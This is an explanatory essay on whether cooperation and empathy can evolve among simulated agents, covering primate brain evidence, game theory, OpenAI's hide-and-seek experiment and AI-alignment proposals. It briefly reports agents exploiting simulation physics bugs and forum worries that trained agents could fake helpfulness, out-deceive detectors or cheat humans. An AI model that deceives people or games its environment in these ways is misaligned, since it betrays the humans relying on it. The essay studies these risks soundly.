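# Whether Cooperation and Empathy Can Evolve Among Agents in Complex Worlds

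## The argument and the terms it depends on

In the study of evolution, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual, often to the disadvantage of the one who acts. It has long puzzled biologists, because an individual that gives resources to others should leave fewer offspring than a neighbour that accepts the help and gives none. Computer scientists have since studied the same puzzle in populations of simulated agents, which are programs that perceive a shared world, act in it and fare better or worse as a result. Some people in both fields suggest that in a complex enough world, other agents are the hardest thing to predict, so evolution will produce agents that understand one another, and that such agents will come to cooperate and perhaps to empathise. A few writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have gone further and proposed raising AI systems in such a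 world, hoping the systems would treat humans well.

The full argument has five steps:

1. In a complex world, an agent that predicts what will happen next does better than one that only reacts.
2. The hardest part of that world to predict is the other agents.
3. Selection therefore favours agents that model one another.
4. Agents that model one another, and that stand to gain from acting together, come to cooperate and to care about one another.
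5. That care extends to humans.

The uncertainty in each step compounds. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole argument about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). If the argument fails, agents might still turn out kind to humans by some other route.

### Who has argued for which steps

The middle step of the argument comes from *The social function of intellect* (1976), in which the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked why apes that reason so well in the laboratory seem to need so little reasoning in the wild. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where they had plenty of food, few predators and not much to do. As far as he could tell, chimpanzees learned to get termites out of a mound by trial and error or by copying an elder. He concluded that the hard problems in an ape's life come from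 dealing with other apes. He illustrated this with Robinson Crusoe, whose life on the island became difficult only when Man Friday arrived. A social animal has to plan ahead, as a chess player does, and work out what others will do from evidence that keeps changing, partly because of its own actions.

From this Humphrey derived an evolutionary "ratchet". An animal's rivals belong to its own breeding community, so any heritable trait that helps it outwit them soon spreads, and the next generation faces cleverer rivals. He expected the process to stop when animals could no longer spare the time for social disputes. The ratchet selects for outwitting rivals, not for kindness, so it would produce schemers as readily as partners. Humphrey introduced kindness separately as sympathy, by which he meant a tendency to identify with a social partner and "make the other's goals to some extent his own".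 He thought sympathy was probably adaptive but admitted that nobody had yet worked out its role in detail. So he argued for the second and third steps but did little more than assert the fourth.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded a Google research group called Paradigms of Intelligence, has defended the first four steps, but not all in one place. *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*, which he wrote with Manyika, describes intelligence as statistical modelling of the future, including one's own future actions. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he attributes feats such as organ transplants to specialisation and to people's ability to model one another in groups. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) adds that primate intelligence scaled with social group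 size, not habitat difficulty, but it cites the anthropologist Robin Dunbar for this and offers no new data. The claim about cooperation appears most plainly in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, a notice for a talk he gave in September 2025. It credits his group's experiments with showing how agents that model each other cooperate more, where classical game theory predicts that they would act selfishly. An event notice is weak support for the most contested step, which depends entirely on those experiments.

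A much shorter version of the argument reaches empathy without relying on cooperation. Jan Kulveit set out this "argument from simulation" in a comment on *Against empathy-by-default*, a post by the researcher Steven Byrnes. Kulveit wrote that other people are the most important part of our environment and are complex and hard to predict, but that each of us has a brain, which is extremely good at simulating a human. The easiest way to guess what someone will do is to run their situation on that brain, and the simulation sets off some of the machinery behind our own feelings, so we feel something similar. Byrnes doubts that such feelings would last as a motive. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) reaches a conclusion close to Kulveit's from the way brains learn what to value, without appealing to social advantage. Kulveit's version works because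 the person simulating and the person being simulated have the same kind of brain. This limit matters for the final step, because an artificial agent trying to predict a human may have no such shortcut.

The final step comes from people concerned with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on values that humans can accept. *Half-baked alignment idea*, a forum post by a user called ozb, proposes training an agent in a world of other agents whose intelligence varies so widely that almost any of them could expect to meet a much smarter one someday. Food would be plentiful, but securing it would take several agents, and a crowd of weaker agents could gang up on a strong one. The rewards would favour tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, with an added bias towards cooperation. ozb hoped that agents would learn to respect weaker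 beings because they wanted stronger beings to respect them, and that a superintelligent AI would treat humans the same way, but admitted to not having thought the idea through.

Readers of the post objected that an agent that leaves the simulation may notice it can do well without cooperating with humans. They also noted that real cooperation is seldom a yes-or-no choice and that an agent can look helpful while doing very little, so the training might set off an arms race between deceivers and the agents trying to detect them. ozb conceded the arms race but replied that genuine altruism is "computationally hard to fake", so agents benefit from having some of it, especially where cooperation brings large rewards and they do not compete much for resources. The only support ozb gave for this was the human case, and humans have often faked altruism successfully. ozb also saw a "key danger" that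 good treatment of other agents would not transfer to humans, and in *More thoughts resulting from my previous post* changed the design to favour humans. *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, another forum proposal, also suggests experiments, which would study how morality emerges among simple AI agents and use evolutionary algorithms to improve the results.

### Behaviour, ability and motive

Cooperation is defined by behaviour, whatever the motive, so a shopkeeper who gives honest change only to keep his customers is cooperating. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants and intends, and to predict its behaviour from that. Either can exist without the other. Bacteria cooperate without any theory of mind, and a good poker player uses theory of mind to beat opponents.

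Empathy is harder to define because the everyday word covers three different things. Cognitive empathy is working out what another agent feels or wants, without necessarily sharing it or caring about it. Affective empathy is coming to feel something like what the other agent feels. Empathic concern is giving weight to the other agent's welfare, for its own sake, when making choices.

A swindler telephones an elderly woman and claims to be from her bank. He shows excellent cognitive empathy when he hears that she is lonely and anxious and correctly guesses which threat will make her pay. If her fear leaves him calm, he has no affective empathy for her. If he finds her fear so unpleasant that he hurries through the call, but he still takes the money, he has affective empathy without empathic concern. He shows empathic concern only if he hangs up because the loss would be bad for her, without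 considering the police or what anyone would say.

Writers often use "empathy" for different members of this trio. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Against Empathy*, uses it for affective empathy, or vicarious emotion, and treats concern as something else. Byrnes uses it only for concern. He calls the ability to put oneself in another's shoes "empathetic simulation", which a torturer could use as well as a nurse. A claim that prediction leads to "empathy" is close to trivial if the word means cognitive empathy, and very bold if it means concern.

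An agent's concern for another also comes in degrees, measured by the other-regarding weight λ (lambda). The agent tries to maximise its own payoff plus λ times the other's. At λ = 0 it is purely self-interested, and at λ = 1 it cares about the other as much as about itself.

### Selection and the donation game

Selection happens when agents differ in a heritable trait that affects how many copies or offspring they leave. An agent's fitness is the number of copies or offspring it is expected to leave under the current rules of selection. Fitness therefore depends on the agent's world, and a change in the rules can make a fit agent unfit.

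A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. The simplest example is the donation game. Two players each decide whether to pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, the player's own first and the partner's second:

| | Partner pays | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player pays** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
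| **Player refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player always scores 1 point more by refusing to cooperate, getting 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the partner refuses. Yet both players do better when both cooperate, because each gets 2 points instead of the 0 they get when both refuse. If agents meet at random, play once and reproduce in proportion to their points, those that refuse take over the population.

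In a single round, a player who can perfectly predict the partner's choice still has no reason to cooperate, because refusing is the better reply to either choice. Prediction can help cooperation only where the partner's behaviour also depends on the player's, as it does when the same two meet again. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 points each, while a player who always refuses gets 3 points from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped you. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those who are known to have helped others.

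Concern changes the choice even in a single round. Paying costs the player 1 point and adds 3λ to its objective, so a player with λ above one third will pay. But selection acts on points. A caring player who meets a refuser ends the round with −1 point and the refuser ends with 3, even though the caring player may be content with the outcome.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning

Artificial evolution is one of the two main ways to produce simulated agents. The experimenter lets a population of slightly different agents act, scores them, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats the cycle. The score may come from a formula, or it may simply be survival and reproduction in the simulated world. Agents don't have to learn during their lifetimes. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes agents evolved in grid worlds, some of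 which could support tens of thousands of agents over millions of time steps. The researchers varied the agents' senses and the size of the world to see which behaviours emerged.

Reinforcement learning changes an agent through its own experience. The experimenter defines a reward, the agent tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that brought more reward become more likely.

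ozb wrote of "evolutionary pressures / RL rewards" (RL is reinforcement learning) as if either would do. But the two can pull in different directions. Take four agents with 3 points each, and a next generation with a fixed number of places that go to copies in proportion to points. Each agent can expect 25 per cent of the places. One of them now hands another 3 points at no cost to itself. The total rises from 12 to 15, and the giver's expected share falls to 20 per cent. A reinforcement learner in the same position still collects its reward of 3 and has no reason to stop giving. Free help among reinforcement learners therefore tells an experimenter little about whether selection would tolerate the habit. The reverse can happen too. Evolution can favour a costly helper whose help goes mostly to its own copies, whereas a learner whose reward is its own points has no reason to help them.

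### What would have to be observed

For selection to favour prediction, agents that anticipate events must leave more copies than agents that only react, even with the extra memory and computation that prediction requires. Their advantage should also grow as the world becomes more complex. For other agents to be the hardest part of that world, forecasts about them must be wrong more often than forecasts about food or weather. These errors must also reduce the number of copies an agent leaves, because an erratic neighbour exerts no selection pressure if no agent needs to predict it.

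Humphrey recognised that his thesis implied a correlation across species between social complexity and individual intelligence, and he named two possible exceptions: wolves, which may have a complex society without the intelligence to match, and orang-utans, which may be intelligent without having a complex society. He complained that there was no agreed measure of either. He wanted a laboratory test of social skill, possibly with a computer-controlled "social robot" as the partner. A simulation allows a cleaner comparison than one between species. The experimenter can run the same world twice, once with partners that adapt and once with partners that follow a fixed script, and see whether the ability to model others evolves only with the adaptive partners. To show that this ability is more than a memory of habits, the agent should change its prediction when a partner's goal or knowledge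 changes, before it has seen the new behaviour.

Cooperation and concern need separate evidence. If modelling causes cooperation, cooperation should fall when the experimenter removes the agents' ability to model one another but leaves the payoffs unchanged. A swindler could pass that test, because he also cooperates while it benefits him. Evidence of concern would be help that leaves the helper worse off and continues even when the helper knows that the recipient cannot repay it and nobody else will learn of it. Testing the fifth and last step requires humans, or convincing stand-ins, who took no part in the training and can neither reward nor punish the agents. Agents that care for one another but cheat these people would satisfy the first four steps and refute the fifth.

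## Building a world in which other agents are the hardest thing to predict

The first three steps of the argument started as a claim about primates. In 1966, ten years before Humphrey's essay, the primatologist Alison Jolly pointed out that social lemurs live in groups much like those of monkeys, yet handle objects far less well. She concluded that primate society came before primate intelligence and shaped it. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten called the idea *Machiavellian Intelligence* in a 1988 collection of that name, which emphasised manipulating others, avoiding manipulation and forming alliances to beat rivals. The general claim, which biologists call the social intelligence hypothesis, is that living with others of their own species posed the hardest problems animals faced, and that their brains grew to solve them.

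If the hypothesis is true, filling a simulated world with agents might lead them to model one another with little further design. Otherwise, the experimenter has to arrange the world so that modelling gives agents an advantage.

### The evidence from primate brains

Humphrey had complained that nobody agreed on how to measure social complexity or intelligence. In the 1990s Robin Dunbar measured social complexity by the average size of a species' groups, and intelligence by its neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) relative to the rest of the brain. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien describes being convinced as a student by Dunbar's graphs, which showed that species living in larger groups had higher ratios, while the share of fruit in a species' diet seemed to make no difference.

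DeCasien, Williams and Higham later challenged that result in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017). They repeated the comparison with newer evolutionary trees and more than 140 species, over three times as many as in earlier studies (World Economic Forum, *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet*, 2017). They sorted the species by diet (leaves, fruit, both, or animal food as well) and measured sociality by group size, social system and mating system. After they allowed for body size and how closely the species were related, diet predicted brain size but sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

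This seriously weakens the social hypothesis, but it does not show that finding fruit was the hard problem. Fruit is richer food than leaves, so it may have helped supply the energy for a large brain that evolved for some other reason. Dunbar's correlation has a similar weakness, because large brains may be what allows animals to live in large groups.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to go beyond correlations by modelling how a growing female should divide her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. She uses skills held in her brain to obtain energy. She may face nature alone, face nature with a partner, compete against another individual, or join a partner to compete against another pair. They took the energy requirements of each tissue from published data, let the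 growth strategy evolve, and searched for the mixture of challenges that best reproduced modern human brains and bodies. In the best mixture, 60 per cent of challenges were ecological, 30 per cent were cooperative, 10 per cent were contests between groups, and almost none were contests between individuals. This mixture produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, close to the real 1.3 kg or so.

Those percentages measure how often each challenge comes up, not how much brain growth it explains. The cooperative challenges made brains smaller in the model, because an individual could rely on her partner's skill and develop less of her own. If that is right, the third and fourth steps of the argument are in tension, because once agents cooperate, selection may stop favoring the intelligence that helped them do so.

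The model also counts against Humphrey's ratchet. Contests between groups, when combined with substantial cooperation, could start an arms race in brain size, but brains did not stay large. Their size cycled or collapsed because energy became so hard to win from large-brained rivals that individuals did better to stop growing and reproduce early. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that ecological challenges worked better because they don't get harder as an individual gains skill, whereas rivals can match those gains.

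McElreath also notes that the model covers only humans, that some of its predictions are sensitive to details such as how skill turns into reproductive success, and that it leaves out culture. Leaving out culture matters a great deal here because human-sized brains appeared in the model only when young individuals kept gaining a good deal from each extra skill, and González-Forero and Gardner suggest that learning from other people may have made this possible. For example, a girl might learn from her aunt where to dig for tubers, using social learning to solve an ecological problem. The model also gives each individual a single level of skill, so nobody in it can be good at reading partners and bad at finding food. It therefore tests what makes brains large, which is only indirect evidence about what makes animals model one another.

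Brain size may be the wrong thing to measure. González-Forero's later model, in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), reproduces the expansion of the human brain without direct selection for brain size. In the model, the brain expands because its size is genetically correlated with ovarian follicles that mature late in development. In an article for the website TheScienceBreaker, DeCasien's team suggests a compromise for humans, in which selection for the skills needed to get meat and seafood came first, and complex social skills then built on the brain changes it produced.

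The primate evidence is too weak to assume that other agents will be the hardest thing to predict in any world that contains them. But an experimenter can design a world where they are, and economists have worked out one set of conditions under which that would matter.

### Why novelty rewards a model of others

Suppose two agents play a game in which the first mover goes left or right, then its partner goes left or right. This gives four possible end points, each holding a different food. With ten foods in the world, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to lay out the game. An agent that learns each layout separately must learn all 5,040, or 630 if it recognises mirror images. An agent that learns its partner's tastes needs to know only which of any two foods the partner would choose, and ten foods make 45 pairs. An eleventh food adds 2,880 layouts but only 10 pairs, so the advantage of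 learning tastes grows as new foods arrive more often.

This count illustrates the idea behind a theorem by the economists Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, but it is not the theorem itself. They imagined a contest between naive and sophisticated agents, all of whom know their own preferences but not those of others. When a naive agent meets a new game, it can consider only its own payoffs. A sophisticated agent watches what others choose, infers what they prefer, and uses that knowledge in new games.

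The two-move game shows the naive agent's problem. Suppose the first mover likes figs best, then nuts, then berries, then leaves, its partner's tastes are unrelated to its own, and the figs are on the left. If the nuts are also on the left, the first mover should go left whatever its partner likes. If the berries are there instead, left is the better choice three times in four, and if the leaves are there, half the time. These three arrangements are equally common, so even the best rule based only on the agent's own tastes will be wrong in a quarter of new games, while an agent that also knows its partner's tastes will always choose correctly.

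The theorem depends on how fast new outcomes arrive, as Robalino and Robson (2014) explain in an earlier version of the paper. When the world has Z outcomes, agents play Z to the power α games before the next outcome arrives, so new outcomes arrive faster when α is lower. Strategies that earn more become more common. In the two-move game, if α is between 1 and 3, sophisticated agents that choose their best reply eventually take over the population of first movers. Modelling other agents makes no difference to the last mover, because it has nobody left to predict.

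For example, if α = 2 and the world has 100 outcomes, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, possible games, because the theorem allows the same outcome to appear at several end points. The agents have played at most a million of them, so a naive agent has seen no more than one in a hundred. But the newest outcome added only 99 new pairs, and the agents will play 10,000 games before another one arrives, which is plenty of time to learn the new preferences.

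If α is above 3, novelty arrives so slowly that naive agents have already seen almost every game. If α is below 1, novelty arrives too fast for anyone to learn from it. In both cases the sophisticated agents lose their clear advantage, and even a small penalty for thinking could let the naive agents win. When α is between 1 and 3, the sophisticated agents keep their advantage despite a small penalty.

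Earlier work by the economist Dale Stahl (1993) had pointed the other way, finding that smarter players often could not drive out simple players who happened to have the right strategy. Robalino and Robson reply that no fixed rule stays right if the games keep changing. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson, 2014) offers some support from people who played a simplified version of the game. They learned their opponents' preferences over time but did not learn complete games, and their play correlated with their scores on two questionnaires that screen for autism.

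The theorem is good evidence for the third step, but its assumptions make other agents easier to model. Every agent can see what others chose in the past, and preferences never change. The populations are large and the agents meet at random, so nobody gains by hiding a preference. If the same few agents kept meeting, one might choose a food it disliked to mislead the others. The sophisticated agents also infer only preferences, while theory of mind includes working out what others believe, even when those beliefs are false.

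The theorem also doesn't support the fourth step. The winners use what they know about others to do the best they can for themselves, so they would still refuse to donate in a single round of the donation game.

Selection favours modelling other agents when they are hard to predict without a model and much easier to predict with one. Unpredictability alone is not enough, because nothing is gained by modelling an agent that acts at random. An experimenter can measure the benefit of modelling by training one forecaster on agents' past movements and another on both their movements and their goals, then comparing the errors. If both do equally badly, the other agents are effectively behaving at random.

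### Agents that set one another problems

Robalino and Robson added new outcomes to their world by hand. In a richer world, the agents might supply the novelty themselves. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call this an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that agents create for one another as they adapt. In their example, someone alone at a Go board tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place the stones around the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the puzzle becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

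An autocurriculum does not always produce better agents. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that plays mostly rock gives way to one that plays mostly paper, then scissors, then rock again, so the agents keep adapting without improving. The same thing can happen in more complex games when agents forget how to beat old strategies, so researchers often train agents against a wide range of their earlier versions. Leibo and colleagues suspect that humans escaped such cycles because of their unusually long cultural memory. An experimenter who sees behaviour change over many generations should therefore check whether the latest agents can beat all the earlier ones.

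The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, built in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders scored a point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers' score was the reverse. The hiders had some time to prepare while the seekers could not move. Nobody rewarded the agents for touching the boxes or ramps, but over hundreds of millions of games they went through six stages:

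| Stage | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together into shelters | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers climb ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
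| Surf defence | Hiders lock every box before they build | Later still |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge. Box surfing was possible only because the simulation oddly let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. Agents also found other flaws in the physics. Experimenters should expect this, because agents can exploit a bug like any other regularity, and a bug may be easier to learn than an opponent's intentions.

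The experiment is good evidence that competition can keep producing new problems, at least for a while. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that their world was "inherently bounded" and would probably not produce a seventh stage without changes. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the agents modelled one another. Trained agents also took five tests, which covered counting hidden boxes, finding the way back to a starting point, locking boxes in the right order and two building tasks. Agents that had played hide-and-seek did slightly better than the comparison agents on three of them. None of the tests measured whether an agent could work out what another agent wanted or knew. A hider that locks up the ramps may expect seekers to use them, or it may just have learned that it does better when the ramps are locked. The teamwork is also weak evidence about cooperation, since teammates all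 received the same reward and none of them could gain by letting the others down.

In *Multi-agent safety*, a 2020 post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo predicts that the most interesting skills of agents trained this way will be ones that nobody rewarded directly. Agents rewarded only for collecting food might come to understand the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The hide-and-seek agents' tool use fits this prediction, since they were not directly rewarded for it. The score alone is therefore a poor guide to whether agents have learned to model each other.

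### Settings that decide whether modelling pays

The variety of situations is probably the most important setting. When Baker and colleagues reduced the random variation in their world, fewer stages appeared, and some hiders just ran away holding boxes as shields. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, draw a similar lesson from research on human evolution. A constant environment may favour innate behaviour, a variable one may favour agents that can switch between several innate behaviours, and one that changes noticeably between generations but slowly within them may favour learning. They therefore recommend tuning the rate of change so that it is fast enough to make agents adapt but leaves enough regularities for earlier adaptations to remain useful. This fits the upper and lower limits in Robalino and Robson's theorem.

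Agents also have to meet often enough for models of each other to be useful, because each meeting is a chance to learn about others and to use what they have learned. A larger map with the same number of agents makes meetings rarer, and the experimenter may mistake the effect of rare meetings for a failure of modelling to evolve. Whether agents meet the same partners again also matters, but mostly for cooperation, which depends on the rules of selection.

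Agents need to infer one another's goals only if they can't observe those goals directly, and they can do so only if they see what others do. In Robalino and Robson's theorem, players see every past choice but not one another's preferences. Hide-and-seek agents see the positions and speeds of others only within a cone in front of them and only when nothing is in the way, so remembering where an opponent was heading could help them. Experiments that vary the agents' senses, like those in the Kempner Institute's grid worlds, could show the effects of what agents can observe.

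Finally, modelling other agents has to use up some resource. In hide-and-seek, every agent had the same neural network and running it used up none of their resources, so an agent that thought hard about its opponents was at no disadvantage to one that didn't. A world like that cannot show that modelling is worth the resources it uses. An experimenter can fix this by making memory and computation use up an agent's energy, whether or not other agents are nearby.

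A rough calculation shows how these settings affect whether a model is worth having. Suppose an agent has 100 encounters in its lifetime and loses 2 points for each wrong prediction. Without a model, it is wrong in a quarter of new situations, as in the two-move game, and never wrong in familiar ones. If 20 of the encounters are new, a perfect model saves it 20 × ¼ × 2 = 10 points. If 80 are new, the model saves 40 points. A model that uses up 15 points over a lifetime is therefore worth having only in the more varied world. If the agent has just 25 encounters, 20 of them new, the model again saves only 10 points, and it is not worth having however varied the world is.

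To check whether a world rewards modelling other agents, the experimenter can evolve reflex agents, which have no memory and always react the same way to the same sight, and release them among agents that can model others. For a fair comparison, the reflex agents should get just as much time to evolve. If they leave at least as many copies as the modellers, the world does not reward modelling. Usually this is because the world is too simple and has too few situations that require modelling, but it may also be changing too fast for anyone to learn. If the modellers do better when the experimenter slows the arrival of new situations, the world was changing too fast.

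Watching agents is not enough to tell whether they model one another, because reflexes can look clever. Robalino and Robson mention a case from research on vervet monkeys, in which a monkey that is losing a fight gives the alarm call for a leopard. Every monkey runs for cover, and the fight ends. The caller may understand that the others fear leopards. It may also have given the call by accident in an earlier fight, found that the fight stopped, and repeated it ever since. In a simulation, the experimenter could move the caller to a group that ignores leopards but flees from eagles, and let it watch them for a while before any fight breaks out. A caller that models the others should give the eagle alarm in its first losing fight, while one that relies on habit will give the leopard alarm again.

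## Setting the rules of selection under which cooperation spreads

An agent that can model others may use that ability to cheat them. Whether it cooperates instead depends mostly on which agents meet and whose copies fill the next generation, both of which the experimenter controls.

When agents meet at random and play the donation game only once, those that refuse to donate take over because they always score 1 point more. Adding foods, walls and weather changes what an agent has to know, but refusing still scores more than donating unless the added complexity also changes the payoffs or who meets whom. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes five mechanisms that can overcome this advantage, each with its own condition on b and c.

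### Relatives and repeated meetings

Suppose that a share x of the population always pay and the rest always refuse. Each agent spends a share r of its meetings with relatives, which play the same way as it does, and the rest with random members of the population. A payer earns b − c with a relative and bx − c, on average, with a random partner. A refuser gets nothing from its relatives, because they refuse too, and bx from a random partner. The payer's advantage is therefore:

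r(b − c) + (1 − r)(bx − c) − (1 − r)bx = rb − c

The condition no longer depends on x, so cooperators do better whenever rb > c, even when they are rare. This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. In the running example, r must be above one third, which is true of full brothers (one half) but not of cousins (one eighth). The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had earlier joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins.

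One third is also the value of λ above which a caring player cooperates in a single round. The thresholds match because Nowak also derives Hamilton's rule by adding the relative's payoff, multiplied by r, to the agent's own. But the rule can hold without any caring. If newborn agents appear beside their parents and move slowly, most of their neighbours are siblings, and a habit of feeding whoever is nearby can spread even among agents with no memory and no model of anyone.

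Unrelated agents need another reason to help each other, and repeated meetings can supply one. Let w be the chance, after each round, that the same two agents play another. The average match then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds. Two tit-for-tat players each earn b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) over an average match. An agent that always refuses to help earns b in the first round against a tit-for-tat player and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists constant refusers if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, w must exceed one third. At exactly one third, the average match lasts one and a half rounds, and two tit-for-tat players each earn 3 points, the same as the refuser.

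Tit-for-tat can resist refusers more easily than it can replace them. A single tit-for-tat player among refusers loses a point in every match, while the refusers get 0 from one another. If w is 0.9, tit-for-tat spreads only once more than one agent in 18 uses it, and if w is 0.5, more than half must use it. A simulation that starts with a mixture of strategies may therefore end in cooperation, while the same simulation started with only refusers never does.

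Tit-for-tat became famous by winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. He concluded that a good strategy does not envy its partner's score, is never the first to refuse, returns both cooperation and refusal, and is not too clever. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, drew random line-ups from 195 strategies and ran 45,600 tournaments. The old winners were no longer near the top, and no strategy did well everywhere. A little envy and some cleverness helped, as did matching one's own rate of cooperation to the tournament average. Tournaments like these show which strategies score well against opponents that researchers chose, but they leave out copying, which changes the mix of opponents in an evolving population.

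### Five conditions for cooperation

In the table, q is the chance that an agent knows its partner's reputation, k is the average number of neighbours, n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups.

| Mechanism | How paying can succeed | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Help goes to relatives that play the same way | r > c/b | Relatedness above 1/3 |
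| Direct reciprocity | The partner returns the help | w > c/b | Chance of another round above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Others help those known to have helped | q > c/b | Chance of knowing a reputation above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | Payers form clusters and help one another | b/c > k | Fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group selection | Groups of payers grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m | Largest group size less than twice the number of groups |

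The network condition comes from *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006). In its model, each agent has fixed neighbours. Cooperators give up c for each neighbour, who then receives b, and defectors give up nothing. When a random agent dies, its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. With the same agents and payoffs, cooperators in the running example can take over a large ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not a square grid, where everyone has four.

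The group model in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) is just as sensitive. Agents help or refuse only within their group, and offspring join their parent's group. A full group sometimes splits in two, and another group then dies out. Refusers do better than helpers inside any mixed group, but groups of helpers grow faster. With 100 groups of up to 100 agents, the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping must be above 2, so a ratio of 3 is enough. If each group also accepts one migrant on average during its lifetime, the ratio must be above 3, so a ratio of 3 is no longer enough.

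These conditions apply to simple cases, in which agents that help or reciprocate compete with agents that refuse to help. The network and group results also assume that points have only a slight effect on reproduction. Nowak leaves out possibilities such as games that agents may decline to play and "green beard" models, in which cooperators recognise one another by an arbitrary label. He doubts that punishment is a separate mechanism, because existing models of it rely on reputation, networks or groups.

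Only direct and indirect reciprocity require an agent to remember what its partner did, or to find out what its partner did to somebody else. Kin, network and group selection can all work on agents that always do the same thing. So if agents in a rich simulated world also breed locally or live in competing groups, their cooperation is poor evidence for the fourth step of the argument. The case for a link between cooperation and intelligence is stronger for indirect reciprocity, because agents must keep track of a changing social network. Nowak suggests that selection for indirect reciprocity, together with language, was decisive in the evolution of human intelligence. If he is right, the cause runs partly in the other direction, with cooperation creating the need to understand others.

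### Extortion

Repeated meetings can also reward a player for exploiting its partner. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An extortioner uses such a strategy to keep its partner's score at a set fraction of its own.

For example, take an extortioner that pays with probability 0.8 after both players have paid, 0.3 after it paid and its partner refused, 0.5 after it refused and its partner paid, and never after both have refused. The partner always ends up with half the extortioner's score. A partner that pays in every round earns about 1.14 points a round, and the extortioner earns 2.29. Paying less often would lower the partner's score, so a partner that cares only about its own points does best to pay every time.

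Extortion does much less well when strategies have to spread. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared it with "generous" zero-determinant strategies, which reward cooperation fully and punish refusal only mildly. A generous player makes sure that if the pair falls short of the 2 points each could have had, it bears the larger part of the loss. If it bears twice its partner's loss, the long-run scores per round, calculated from Stewart and Plotkin's formulas, are these:

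| Player's own score | Against a generous player | Against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous player** | 2 | 0.67 |
| **Extortioner** | 1.33 | 0 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner earns 1.33 and the generous player earns 0.67. But against either kind of opponent, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would, so generous players spread in a large population. In a population of two, the extortioner wins because its only rival is the player it is exploiting. Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, also with b = 3 and c = 1. Each population started with an extortionate strategy, and on average the populations evolved to generosity. When they allowed any strategy based only on the previous round, all but very small populations spent a disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies.

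The result depends on strategies being copied within one population. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) paired each human subject with a computer program in a long laboratory game, and the extortionate program did better than the generous one. This is consistent with *From extortion to generosity*, because a program that scored well in the laboratory was not copied. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution in one population, though it can help cooperation get started. Extortion's prospects are much better if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. The payoffs in the table suggest that this is because an extortioner that plays only against the other population never meets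 another extortioner, so it never gets the 0. Humans and artificial agents would also be separate populations, so generosity that evolved among agents might not extend to people.

### Unpredictable food and unpredictable partners

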